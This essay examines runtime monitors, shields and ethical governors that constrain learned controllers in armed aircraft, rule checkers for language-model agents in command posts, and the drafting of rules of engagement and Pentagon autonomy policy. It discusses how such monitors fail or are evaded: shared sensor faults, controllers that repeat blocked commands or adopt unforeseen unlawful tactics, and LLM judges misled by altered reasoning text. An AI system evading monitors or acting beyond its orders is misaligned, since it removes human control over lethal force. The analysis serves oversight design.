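At 2,000 feet the jets would still comply with the rule, but the backup could no longer prevent a breach. The calculation is cautious because it assumes the jets keep closing at full speed until the manoeuvre is complete. If the closing speed fell steadily over the two seconds, 2,100 feet would be enough. But a hard turn reduces the closing speed only slightly at first, so engineers shouldn't rely on the smaller figure.

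The distance needed depends heavily on closing speed. A jet closing on another at 100 feet a second needs only 700 feet, so a monitor that always acted at 3,700 feet would block ordinary chases.

Sensor errors and delays push the switching point further out. Suppose the measured distance may be 150 feet too long, the measured closing speed may be 50 feet a second too low, and the backup takes an extra 0.2 seconds to start. The monitor then has to act at

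500 + 150 + 1,650 × 2.2 = 4,280 feet

Intervening at the extra distance also blocks some lawful manoeuvres. The monitor overrides a controller that would have turned away safely at 4,000 feet, and it interrupts jets that would have passed each other at a lawful distance. It can avoid some of these interruptions by predicting how far apart the jets will pass, but at 4,280 feet an error of five degrees in the predicted direction shifts the pass by about 370 feet. The monitor must therefore intervene whenever it predicts a pass closer than about 870 feet. If the controller's lawful passes were spread evenly between 500 and 1,500 feet, this would block 37% of them.

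A monitor that acts this early is acceptable in training, although it would block Heron's head-on gun pass. In combat, it would turn the aircraft away from an enemy flying straight at it, so somebody has to load different rules before the mission.

The two-second figure also assumes that the other pilot doesn't turn to follow.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Monitors of this kind already save lives. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity over Arizona. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then levelled the wings and pulled the jet up, and it recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

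Auto GCAS is a Simplex design in which the unverified controller is a human pilot. It repeatedly predicts the path a recovery maneuver would take and compares it with a terrain map plus a safety margin. If the path would enter the margin, the system flies the maneuver, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Air Combat Command reports that the tests, which ended in 2010, included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 0.2% in the conditions tested.

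Hobbs and colleagues list the priorities of a collision-avoidance system's designers as doing no harm, not interfering with the pilot, and only then preventing collisions. The system can't prevent collisions if pilots switch it off, and one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make them do so. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers counted a recovery as a nuisance if it began while the pilot still had more than 1.5 seconds to pull up. An aircraft flown by a neural network has no pilot to lose trust in the monitor, but a commander may well order it off if false alarms keep causing aircraft to lose fights.

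Enforcing rules of engagement automatically is harder than preventing a crash into the ground, because the ground doesn't move, maps show where it is, and pulling up nearly always helps. The monitor also has to handle failures differently. Auto GCAS stays off if a subsystem it needs has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground, but a monitor on a gun should usually block fire when it fails.

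### Shields built from formal rules

Software can also generate a monitor directly from a rule in temporal logic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced this method for learned controllers and called the monitor a shield. Building a shield requires the rule and an approximate model of when each action is unsafe, but no knowledge of the network's inner workings. Unlike a simple check of the current state, a shield can keep track of earlier events. For example, if an order requires a radio warning 30 seconds before firing, the shield blocks the firing command until 30 seconds after the aircraft transmits the warning.

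A shield can fail if its model of what happens after each action is wrong. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the single model with a range of possible probabilities for what happens after each action. Their shield keeps the chance of obeying the rule above a chosen threshold even in the worst case within that range. They also prove that it allows every policy that meets this standard, so it doesn't block more than the uncertainty requires. The range can come from repeated sampling, which works for gusts of wind but much less well for enemy pilots, who can change what they do after the sampling ends.

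### The ethical governor

In 2009, Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at Georgia Tech published the first detailed design for a monitor that blocks unlawful fire. They called it an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine at a safe speed.

The governor sits between a robot's control software and its weapons. When the software orders an attack, the governor checks it against prohibitions from the law and the rules of engagement, and against obligations from the rules of engagement. It allows the attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation requires it. It then searches for the weapon and release point that would cause the least incidental damage. If even that damage is too high for the target's stated importance, it blocks the attack.

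Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated uncrewed aircraft. In one scenario, the governor blocked an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because a rule protected the cemetery. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, although the bomb might still have killed the people in the taxi.

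Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, objected that the governor relied entirely on information from sensing systems that nobody had yet developed. The governor could not itself tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. Sharkey also argued that the governor addressed only the easy part of proportionality, choosing the weapon that does the least harm, and not the hard part, deciding whether to attack at all. If better aim reduces the deaths from a strike near a school from 200 children to 50, somebody still has to decide whether the target justifies 50 deaths. Sharkey went too far in adding that the governor had no inference engine, since the prototype used a logic interpreter. However, the interpreter could only process the facts it received.

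Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, objected to the comparison with a steam engine because an engine's owner wants its governor to work, whereas the people who build and operate an armed robot may have interests that conflict with the governor's restrictions. The design gives this objection some support, because it let operators deactivate rules and set the certainty required to identify a target. Matthias also argued that the governor failed to distinguish between laws, rules of engagement and moral rules, and could remove ethical decisions from public scrutiny.

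In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin replied that the prototype was only one of several "baby-steps" and nowhere near ready for use. He argued that robots could take more risks than soldiers to protect civilians, because they needn't defend themselves when a target's identity is uncertain. Arkin (2015) proposed restricting such weapons to narrow missions in wars between states, with humans able to override them, and supported a moratorium until research settled whether the weapons could reduce civilian deaths. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow accepts that narrow missions make lawful targets much easier to identify, but he objects that Arkin's standard, doing better than human soldiers, depends on a contested view of ethics that judges actions by their results.

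Sharkey's objection is convincing against a governor that authorises attacks, because it could authorise an attack on a hospital it failed to recognise. The objection is weaker if the governor can only block attacks. A governor that recognised half of all hospitals would still prevent some unlawful attacks, provided commanders didn't relax other precautions because of it.

### Language-model agents in command posts

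In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, a project in which AI agents will search intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. A language-model agent affects other systems only through tool calls, which are structured requests such as an order to move a drone. Richard and colleagues describe checkers that examine each request as the model issues it and block any that breaks a rule before it takes effect. A rule might require an officer's authorisation for any request that moves an armed drone.

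In one version, before deployment, engineers formally verify a policy on what the agent may do. The checker then only compares each request with that policy, which takes much less computation than the verification. The checker should also refuse calls to tools that the policy doesn't mention, because the agent may gain tools after certification.

Checking the request is safer than asking another language model to judge the agent's explanation. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised such judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%.

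Some rules can't be checked exactly, so researchers have proposed contracts that an agent satisfies with at least a stated probability. A contract needs to specify whether that probability applies to each action or to a series of actions. If an agent complies with a rule in 99.9% of actions, independently each time, it has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 actions without a breach. That may be tolerable for a rule about the format of a report, but not for a rule about releasing a weapon.

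Researchers have tested these methods in only a narrow range of operating conditions. A mission goal in ordinary language is also less specific than the properties a checker can prove, so Richard and colleagues recommend using the methods for the outer limits of an agent's behaviour. For example, a checker can guarantee that an agent never gives orders to another unit's drones, but not that a plan reflects what the commander wanted.

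### How monitors fail

A monitor that uses the learned controller's sensors is subject to the same sensor errors. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicating a system gives little protection against faults that affect both copies, and that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces such faults. Suppose a radar and an infrared camera each miss one aircraft in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss one aircraft in a million. But if a tenth of the radar's misses occur in weather that also makes the camera miss the aircraft, both miss about one in 10,000.

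Sometimes every available action breaks a rule. A jet at its minimum altitude, too slow to climb, might have an airliner on its right, the edge of its zone on its left and another aircraft ahead. A monitor that can only reject commands would reject all of them. It needs a ranking of the rules, of the same kind that conflicting orders require. Separate monitors must share that ranking, or one may command a dive to avoid an aircraft while another commands a climb to avoid the ground.

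Doing nothing can also be dangerous. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its backup needs somewhere to circle and enough fuel to do it. A ship's defensive gun that holds fire because of a nearby airliner may let a missile through. If a monitor switches off the laser that guides a falling bomb because a civilian has appeared, the bomb keeps falling and may land somewhere worse. The backup should instead steer the bomb towards empty ground that the crew chose beforehand.

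If the learned controller was trained without the monitor, an intervention may leave it in a position it cannot handle. It may also repeat the blocked command as soon as it regains control.

### Training with and without the monitor

Developers can avoid that last problem by training the controller with the monitor in place, but the controller may come to depend on it, as Yun and colleagues' drone controller did. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 controllers with various monitors or none. They varied the learning algorithm, the penalties, and whether the controller learned which command the monitor had substituted. They repeated each combination from ten random starts and tested every finished controller with the monitor on and off.

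Training with a monitor always carried a risk that the policy would come to depend on it. Monitors that switched to a backup at the edge of a precomputed safe set interfered least with learning. Algorithms that learn only from their current policy's actions gained more from a monitor than those that also learn from other data. A well-designed reward was essential in every case. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier studies of safe training methods, almost all the reported improvements disappeared once they made the comparisons fair.

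Their result makes the more favourable findings harder to interpret. In the original shielding experiments, controllers with a shield did at least as well as those without one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller trained behind a filter can eventually perform as well as the safety rules permit. But real training stops long before that point, and the proof doesn't show that the controller will be safe after the filter is removed.

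*Learning When to Act* (2026) studied controllers that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Controllers trained without a shield needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many commands as those trained with one. In a variant with a fixed waiting time, the shield intervened on 80.6% of steps in a pendulum-balancing task, so a perfect safety record there would be mostly due to the shield.

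Developers should probably train the controller with the monitor that the aircraft will carry, penalise it for triggering the monitor, and then test it in a simulator with the monitor off. This test shows what would happen if the monitor failed. Reviewers should also check how often the monitor intervened, because a rise after retraining may be the first sign of a new tactic.

### Rules a monitor can guarantee

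The strongest guarantees cover the system's own actions. A monitor can block an aircraft from firing if its orders have expired, if it has no code from a human operator, or if it has already fired six times in the past 60 minutes. Holding fire satisfies all of these rules, so the enemy can't force the aircraft to break them. A ban on firing outside a zone is almost as secure, as long as the monitor also blocks the aircraft from firing when its position data is unreliable.

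Enforcing limits on movement is less certain because it depends on the backup. A monitor can keep a working aircraft above a minimum altitude or inside a boundary if the monitor acts early enough and the wind stays within the assumed range. It can keep the aircraft at least 500 feet from another only if the other pilot's manoeuvres also stay within assumed limits.

A monitor can also enforce some rules about sequences of actions, such as one that bans an uncrewed vehicle from firing for ten minutes after it raises a white panel. That rule would prevent the crudest form of fake surrender, but not one in which the vehicle only stops and lowers its gun.

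Duties to act are harder to enforce than prohibitions. A monitor can block firing until the sensors have searched an area for civilians, but it can't guarantee that the search will find them. Neither a monitor nor a proof can guarantee compliance with rules that depend on who is actually present or what they intend.

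## Writing rules of engagement for a system that learned its tactics

When no proof or monitor can enforce a rule, commanders have to deal with it through the orders they give for a mission. For example, they can send a patrol where civilians are unlikely to be, or reserve some decisions for a person. Orders for a learned controller also have to spell out much that a pilot would know without being told.

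### How armed forces draft and change the rules

The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) describes the usual procedure for writing rules of engagement. Operations officers lead a planning cell that includes legal and policy advisers and specialists in air, land or sea operations. The cell works from a menu of numbered rules. For instance, series 31 covers target identification and series 102 covers air-to-air engagements. Where a rule contains the word "SPECIFY", the drafters replace it with a range, a type of weapon or some other detail. National authorities or the governing body of an organisation such as the United Nations then approve the rules.

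A commander who needs a rule that is not in force sends a request up the chain of command. If the higher authority agrees, it sends back an authorisation, and a further message puts the rule into effect. Commanders may make the rules stricter for their own units but cannot loosen them. A senior commander can also "retain" a rule, so that units may use it only with that commander's approval. The United States also has standing rules for its forces. According to the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), the version then in force dated from June 2005.

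In Cole and colleagues' handbook, commanders must assume that they have no authority for an action the rules don't mention, apart from self-defence. A learned controller, by contrast, can take any action its software doesn't block, so it could fire warning shots even if its orders left them out, which an officer would not do.

The handbook also keeps tactical instructions out of rules of engagement. The rules authorise force, and commands about how to apply it are left to commanders' judgement. This assumes that a commander or a pilot picks each tactic. A learned controller's tactics come from training, so an officer has to exercise that judgement before the mission, using the testers' records. Commanders are supposed to reassess their rules when the enemy's tactics change, and they also have to reassess them when retraining changes the controller's tactics.

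### What a pilot adds to an order

Suppose an order authorises attacks on enemy aircraft in a zone until 18:00, and the two governments announce a ceasefire at noon. A pilot who hears the news will hold fire and ask for instructions, although the order hasn't changed. A learned controller will keep attacking until 18:00 unless somebody sends it a new command.

Governments rely on people to interpret orders according to their purpose. Political leaders sometimes add plain-language guidance on their aims, so that commanders can respond sensibly as events develop. A controller whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds can't use such guidance. A language model could read it and adjust the controller's limits, but then testers would have to check the language model too.

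Pilots and commanders also ask for clarification when a rule is unclear, and the handbook requires commanders to do so immediately. A learned controller doesn't signal uncertainty unless engineers build in a way to do so, and even then the signal may be wrong. For example, KataGo often rated its chance of winning above 99% until one move before it lost its ring of stones.

Drafters need to decide separately how an uncrewed aircraft may defend itself. Mission rules generally preserve a unit's right to self-defence, but an uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board to protect. If the drafters don't address this, a controller that has learned to shoot first whenever a radar locks on to the aircraft will do the same on patrol. A sensible order might let the aircraft evade but not fire.

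Turning the law into coherent rules of engagement is hard even when the rules are for human troops, according to Carswell, a former military lawyer who later worked for the ICRC. For a learned controller, drafters must also put the rules into a form that software can check.

### Approving tactics, forbidding them, or setting limits

The most cautious order lists the tactics a controller may use and forbids everything else. The staff need a record and a legal opinion for every tactic on the list, plus software that can recognise during a fight which tactic the aircraft is using. Recognising a tactic is difficult because many begin the same way. A head-on gun pass, for example, looks like a head-on missile attack until the aircraft fires.

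When a new tactic appears, the software either blocks it or misclassifies it as an approved one. Blocking is legally safer, but it switches the aircraft to its backup in the middle of a fight, and such switches could be frequent. Suppose testers have named 97% of the clips in their recordings and a typical fight contains ten clips. If the unnamed clips are spread at random, about 26% of fights (1 − 0.97^10) will contain at least one unnamed clip.

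An order can instead forbid particular tactics, such as fake surrender, and allow the rest. The staff then need good evidence that the search found the unlawful tactics, and a condition for each that a monitor can check. This order interrupts far fewer fights, but it doesn't stop new unlawful tactics, and people may not notice them either. If the Good–Turing estimate puts the chance of an unseen type of behaviour at 0.06% per fight, a force should expect about one such case in 2,000 fights, assuming the war resembles the tests. Close variants of a forbidden tactic can also get past the monitor.

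The remaining design lets the system choose its own tactics within limits on area, time, target class and weapon. A British working paper from 2018 leaned toward this design. According to C4ISRNET, it required any new weapon to let operators comply with rules of engagement set by humans. It also noted that existing guided weapons can't arbitrarily change the parameters of an attack after launch.

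For this design, the staff need evidence that the monitor enforces the limits and an argument that any tactic inside them would be acceptable, including tactics nobody has seen. That argument is fairly strong against enemy warplanes over an empty sea. The system can use a new tactic, and the limits contain the harm as long as the sea stays empty. But the limits don't prevent unlawful conduct inside the zone. For example, an aircraft that fires on a pilot descending by parachute breaks the law in any zone, at any hour and with any weapon.

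A combat order should probably start with limits and add a short list of forbidden conduct. A list of approved conduct makes more sense for training flights near crewed aircraft, where interrupting a fight does very little harm.

### The test near Bakhmut

Ukraine has tried an order that consisted almost entirely of an area limit. In a 2024 test that became public in 2026, ten drones attacked whatever their software identified as a target in a chosen field near Bakhmut. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the drones killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people to die in an attack by fully autonomous drones.

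Under an order like this, legality depends almost entirely on the choice of field and hour. The operators need good grounds to believe that only enemy soldiers who are still fighting will be there. An area limit does not protect a medic who arrives or a soldier who is already lying wounded.

Nothing shows that self-play produced the drones' behaviour. Image recognition and a pre-programmed dive could explain it, so the test provides evidence about how people write orders but little evidence about discovered tactics. If the drones had learned how to attack, the same order would also have left open whether they returned to attack survivors.

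### A sample order for an air-defence patrol

In this invented example, two states are at war. Four uncrewed fighters patrol over the sea to protect a port, and a duty officer supervises them from a ground station. The right-hand column traces each line of the order to a test result, a monitor or a human decision.

| Line | Order | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fly only with version 12 of the learned controller, version 4 of the monitor and the approved processor | Test result: the measured violation rates apply only to this combination |
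| 2 | Attack only between 06:00 and 12:00 on 14 March | Monitor: blocks firing outside these hours |
| 3 | Stay inside the patrol zone and above 5,000 feet | Human decision: the staff chose a zone where a week of radar records showed no civil flights. Monitor: turns the aircraft back before it reaches a boundary |
| 4 | Attack only aircraft that the duty officer has declared hostile in the last two minutes | Human decision. Monitor: checks the declaration and its age |
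| 5 | Fire no more than two missiles at any target | Human decision. Monitor: counts the missiles |
| 6 | Stay 500 feet from friendly aircraft. The limit does not apply to hostile aircraft | Human decision: the training rule does not apply in combat. Monitor: keeps the distance if friendly pilots also do so |
| 7 | Hold fire if the sensors detect a civil aircraft within ten miles of the target | Monitor. Test result: the sensors detected 1,994 of 2,000 civil aircraft |
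| 8 | Do not attack an aircraft again after hitting it, unless the duty officer orders it | Test result: unordered second attacks in 31 of 20,000 random fights. Monitor: blocks them |
| 9 | When under attack, evade, but do not fire at an aircraft that nobody has declared hostile | Human decision: there is no crew to protect. Monitor: blocks the shot |
| 10 | If the radio link fails for ten seconds, stop attacking and fly to the holding area | Monitor. Test result: no failures in 3,000 simulated link losses |
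| 11 | Suspend the patrol if the monitor blocks more than three commands in an hour | Test result: an average of 0.4 blocked commands an hour. Human decision: the duty officer suspends |

A line such as "avoid harm to civilians" would have nothing in the right-hand column, so it doesn't belong in an order to the aircraft. The staff still have that duty and try to meet it through lines 3, 4 and 7.

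Line 7 covers only the civil aircraft that the sensors detect, and in the tests the sensors missed 0.3% of civil aircraft. If a civil aircraft strays close to one fight in 10,000, an undetected one will be close to about three fights in ten million. This estimate assumes that the sensors are no more likely to miss an aircraft near a fight than any other. But storms may push airliners off their routes just when the sensors work badly, so the real figure could be much higher.

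Line 4 matters most legally. An airliner flying at 800 feet a second covers about 18 miles in two minutes. If the radar confuses two aircraft in that time, the duty officer's declaration may end up attached to the wrong one. The staff could shorten the period from two minutes to 30 seconds, but the officer would have to confirm each target four times as often.

The order also has military disadvantages. Line 8 will allow some damaged enemy aircraft to get home, and line 10 means an enemy can stop the patrol from fighting by jamming the radio. The commander has to decide whether these disadvantages are acceptable, and could relax line 10 only by giving up part of the human control in line 4.

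### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human input once activated, while semi-autonomous ones attack only targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires both kinds to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force.

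Both also go through realistic testing against adaptive opponents. The tests must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which covers tactics the system discovers. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request input from the operator.

Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as operator-supervised systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a base. The deputy secretary can waive the approvals in cases of urgent military need.

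Semi-autonomous weapons don't need these approvals. Under the directive, an operator can select a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a target, but not a whole model of aircraft. Line 4 of the sample order would therefore make the patrol semi-autonomous, provided its software had no autonomous mode. If the staff replaced that line with permission to attack any enemy bomber in the zone, the aircraft would need both approvals. The requirement depends on who picks the target, not on how the software learned to fight, so a controller with very strange tactics can avoid the senior review, though it still needs testing and a legal review.

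Changes made after a weapon has passed its initial operational tests need further tests to check that critical safety features still work. Testers must look for new "operating states" and test each one. This suits software with modes such as search, track and attack, but a retrained network can fight quite differently without gaining a new mode. A modified weapon needs new senior approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the old approval no longer covers it. As with the legal triggers for a new review, somebody has to compare the old and new behaviour to tell whether new approval is needed.

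Before fielding, officials must also verify that people can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Reprogramming a learned controller usually means retraining it, which may introduce other tactics. Tightening the monitor or the order is a safer quick fix.

### Whether the 2023 text still stands

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. A week later, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) told the defence secretary in a letter that a rushed update could weaken safeguards against attacks on civilians and friendly troops. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) called for a more modest update of the definitions.

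The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force, though the department could have issued a revision without publicising it.

Congress may also write some of the requirements into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill in June that would make the existing review process a legal requirement, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it on its own authority.

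In October, however, a congressional watchdog found that the Pentagon's AI weapons and other AI projects do not always follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds. Under the directive, that office decides how much extra testing a changed weapon needs.

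### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. It would be the twelfth combatant command, Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Each service will set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

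The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November. The Pentagon is to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Creating it requires a law. If Congress doesn't pass one, the memo says, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

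Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which could change who checks a learned controller. Under Directive 3000.09, the services develop weapons, test them and certify their operators, and combatant commanders must use the weapons in ways consistent with those tests. If one headquarters both developed and used the weapons, a pilot's report of a strange manoeuvre might reach the developers within hours. But a general who wanted more drones in the air would also oversee the people who decide whether they are ready. Congress could address this by keeping the testers and lawyers outside the command.

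### Briefing the operators

Directive 3000.09 requires the services to train operators in what a system can and can't do, and to review that training periodically. For a learned controller, the training should cover its known tactics. A duty officer watching four aircraft can't remember sixty tactics, so the staff have to choose which to brief. The most useful are those that require the officer to act and those that look like a malfunction. For example, the Have Remy controller banked right in order to go left, which would have alarmed anyone who hadn't heard about it.

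A briefing can also make harmful behaviour look normal. If the card for the sample patrol states only that the aircraft sometimes turn back towards a target they have hit, the duty officer may watch an unlawful second attack without concern. The entry should describe where normal behaviour ends and what to do then:

*May turn back towards an aircraft it has hit. The monitor should block a second shot unless you have ordered it. If the aircraft fires anyway, switch off its weapons and report.*

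Operators should also know about gaps in the testers' knowledge, including how many recordings remain unexplained and which conditions nobody has tested. Every card has to carry the software's version number, because a card for version 11 may be dangerously wrong for version 12.

### Logging and suspension

The Senate committee's draft would require systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic". A neural network contains no readable logic to record, but if the log holds the network's inputs, outputs and version, investigators can replay a decision as testers replay a simulated fight. Suppose the controller makes 50 decisions a second, each using 200 four-byte numbers. The log grows by 144 megabytes an hour, which is easy to store. Video takes much more space.

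The log should also contain the duty officer's declarations, the order in force, any loss of the radio link, and every command that the monitor blocked, because blocked commands show what the controller would have done. The Senate draft would set up a central repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so that units could learn from each other.

Drones that explode on their targets destroy their own logs. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that when the enemy jams the drones' radio links, nobody can establish what the drones detected, even afterwards. The only reliable record is what the crew loaded before launch. This is a good reason to confine such drones to places where the limits on area and time are enough to make an attack lawful.

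The duty officer should be able to suspend a patrol at once, without first proving that something is wrong. Good grounds include a breach of any rule, a manoeuvre that nobody can identify, a failed sensor, and new facts such as airliners diverting into the zone. Because every copy of the software shares the same flaws, a serious breach by one aircraft should ground every aircraft that runs it. A higher commander should decide when they fly again, after testers have replayed the log and found what triggered the breach.

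Some suspensions will be false alarms. In the sample order, the monitor blocks an average of 0.4 commands an hour. If the blocks are independent, about one hour in 1,300 will have more than three. In practice, blocks will probably cluster, since one difficult fight can produce several, so the staff should set the threshold from recorded patrols instead of this calculation.

An enemy who learns the threshold can also provoke suspensions on purpose. Gallego warns that adversaries might do worse by manipulating hastily fielded weapons into harming civilians or allied troops, so that the host country expels American forces. Commanders can reduce the problem of provoked suspensions by restricting the patrol before grounding it, for example by switching off the guns or shrinking the zone. After an unlawful attack, however, grounding the aircraft is the only safe response.

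### Who answers for an unforeseen tactic

If a tactic surprises a commander because the briefing left out what testers had recorded, whoever prepared the briefing is at fault. A commander who sends aircraft into untested conditions is responsible for what follows. Developers who deliver a retrained network without comparing it with the old one share the blame with the officer who accepts it.

Responsibility is harder to assign for a tactic that a thorough search missed. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks a commander is unlikely to face prosecution if the system kills people unforeseeably while nobody can observe it, because international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. He also criticises the text from the Geneva talks for giving no responsibility to the companies that build these systems.

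The state may still be liable, because Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces and requires it to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. A victim's government wouldn't have to identify a guilty individual, but it would have to show that the attack broke the law. A force can claim that a tactic surprised it only the first time the system uses it, because the tactic is then recorded in the force's logs.

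Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the June US memorandum leaves accountability for AI in the military chain of command instead of giving it to outside regulators. But the memorandum's passage on commanders' accountability concerns civil liberties and privacy, so it settles little about unlawful attacks.

Naming a responsible officer for each line of the order would help. In the sample order, the head of the planning staff would answer for the choice of zone, the duty officer for each declaration that an aircraft is hostile, and the head of testing for the claim that the sensors detect nearly every civil aircraft.

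### The final decision and the whole system

Much of the international debate concerns whether a person makes the final decision to attack. If that decision is what matters, the sample patrol is acceptable because an officer declares every target hostile, and how the software learned to fight hardly matters. This view has practical advantages because a person who can refuse may catch an error that no tester foresaw, and an investigator knows whom to question first.

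Mitt Regan of the Georgetown University Law Center considers this focus too narrow. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War* (2026), Regan treats an AI-enabled weapon as a "sociotechnical system" of people, machines, and institutional rules and practices. Whether the weapon complies with the law depends on how these work together. Regan sees opportunities and duties for people to build in legal limits at every stage, from discussions before development through testing, legal review and training to the review after deployment.

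Regan's example is Iran Air Flight 655. People aboard the Vincennes made the final decision to fire, and they shot down an airliner. Regan attributes the disaster to how the crew and their display worked together. People had identified flaws in the display's design earlier in the system's life, but nobody had corrected them.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly proposes that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should be treated as a weapon system in its own right, whichever drone carries out the attack.

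Regan's view fits learned controllers better. The duty officer can declare an aircraft hostile, but has perhaps a second or two to prevent another shot at its crew as they bail out. Whether the fighter takes that shot depends on the reward its developers chose and on whether the monitor blocks it. The officer's own decision also depends on how the display was designed. If it shows every radar contact with the same confidence, the officer can't tell which ones to doubt.

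The weakness of Regan's view is that dozens of people can share responsibility without any of them feeling it, so the names beside the lines matter. In the sample order, only lines 4, 8 and 11 require the duty officer to decide something during the patrol. The other eight depend on people who finished their work before take-off.
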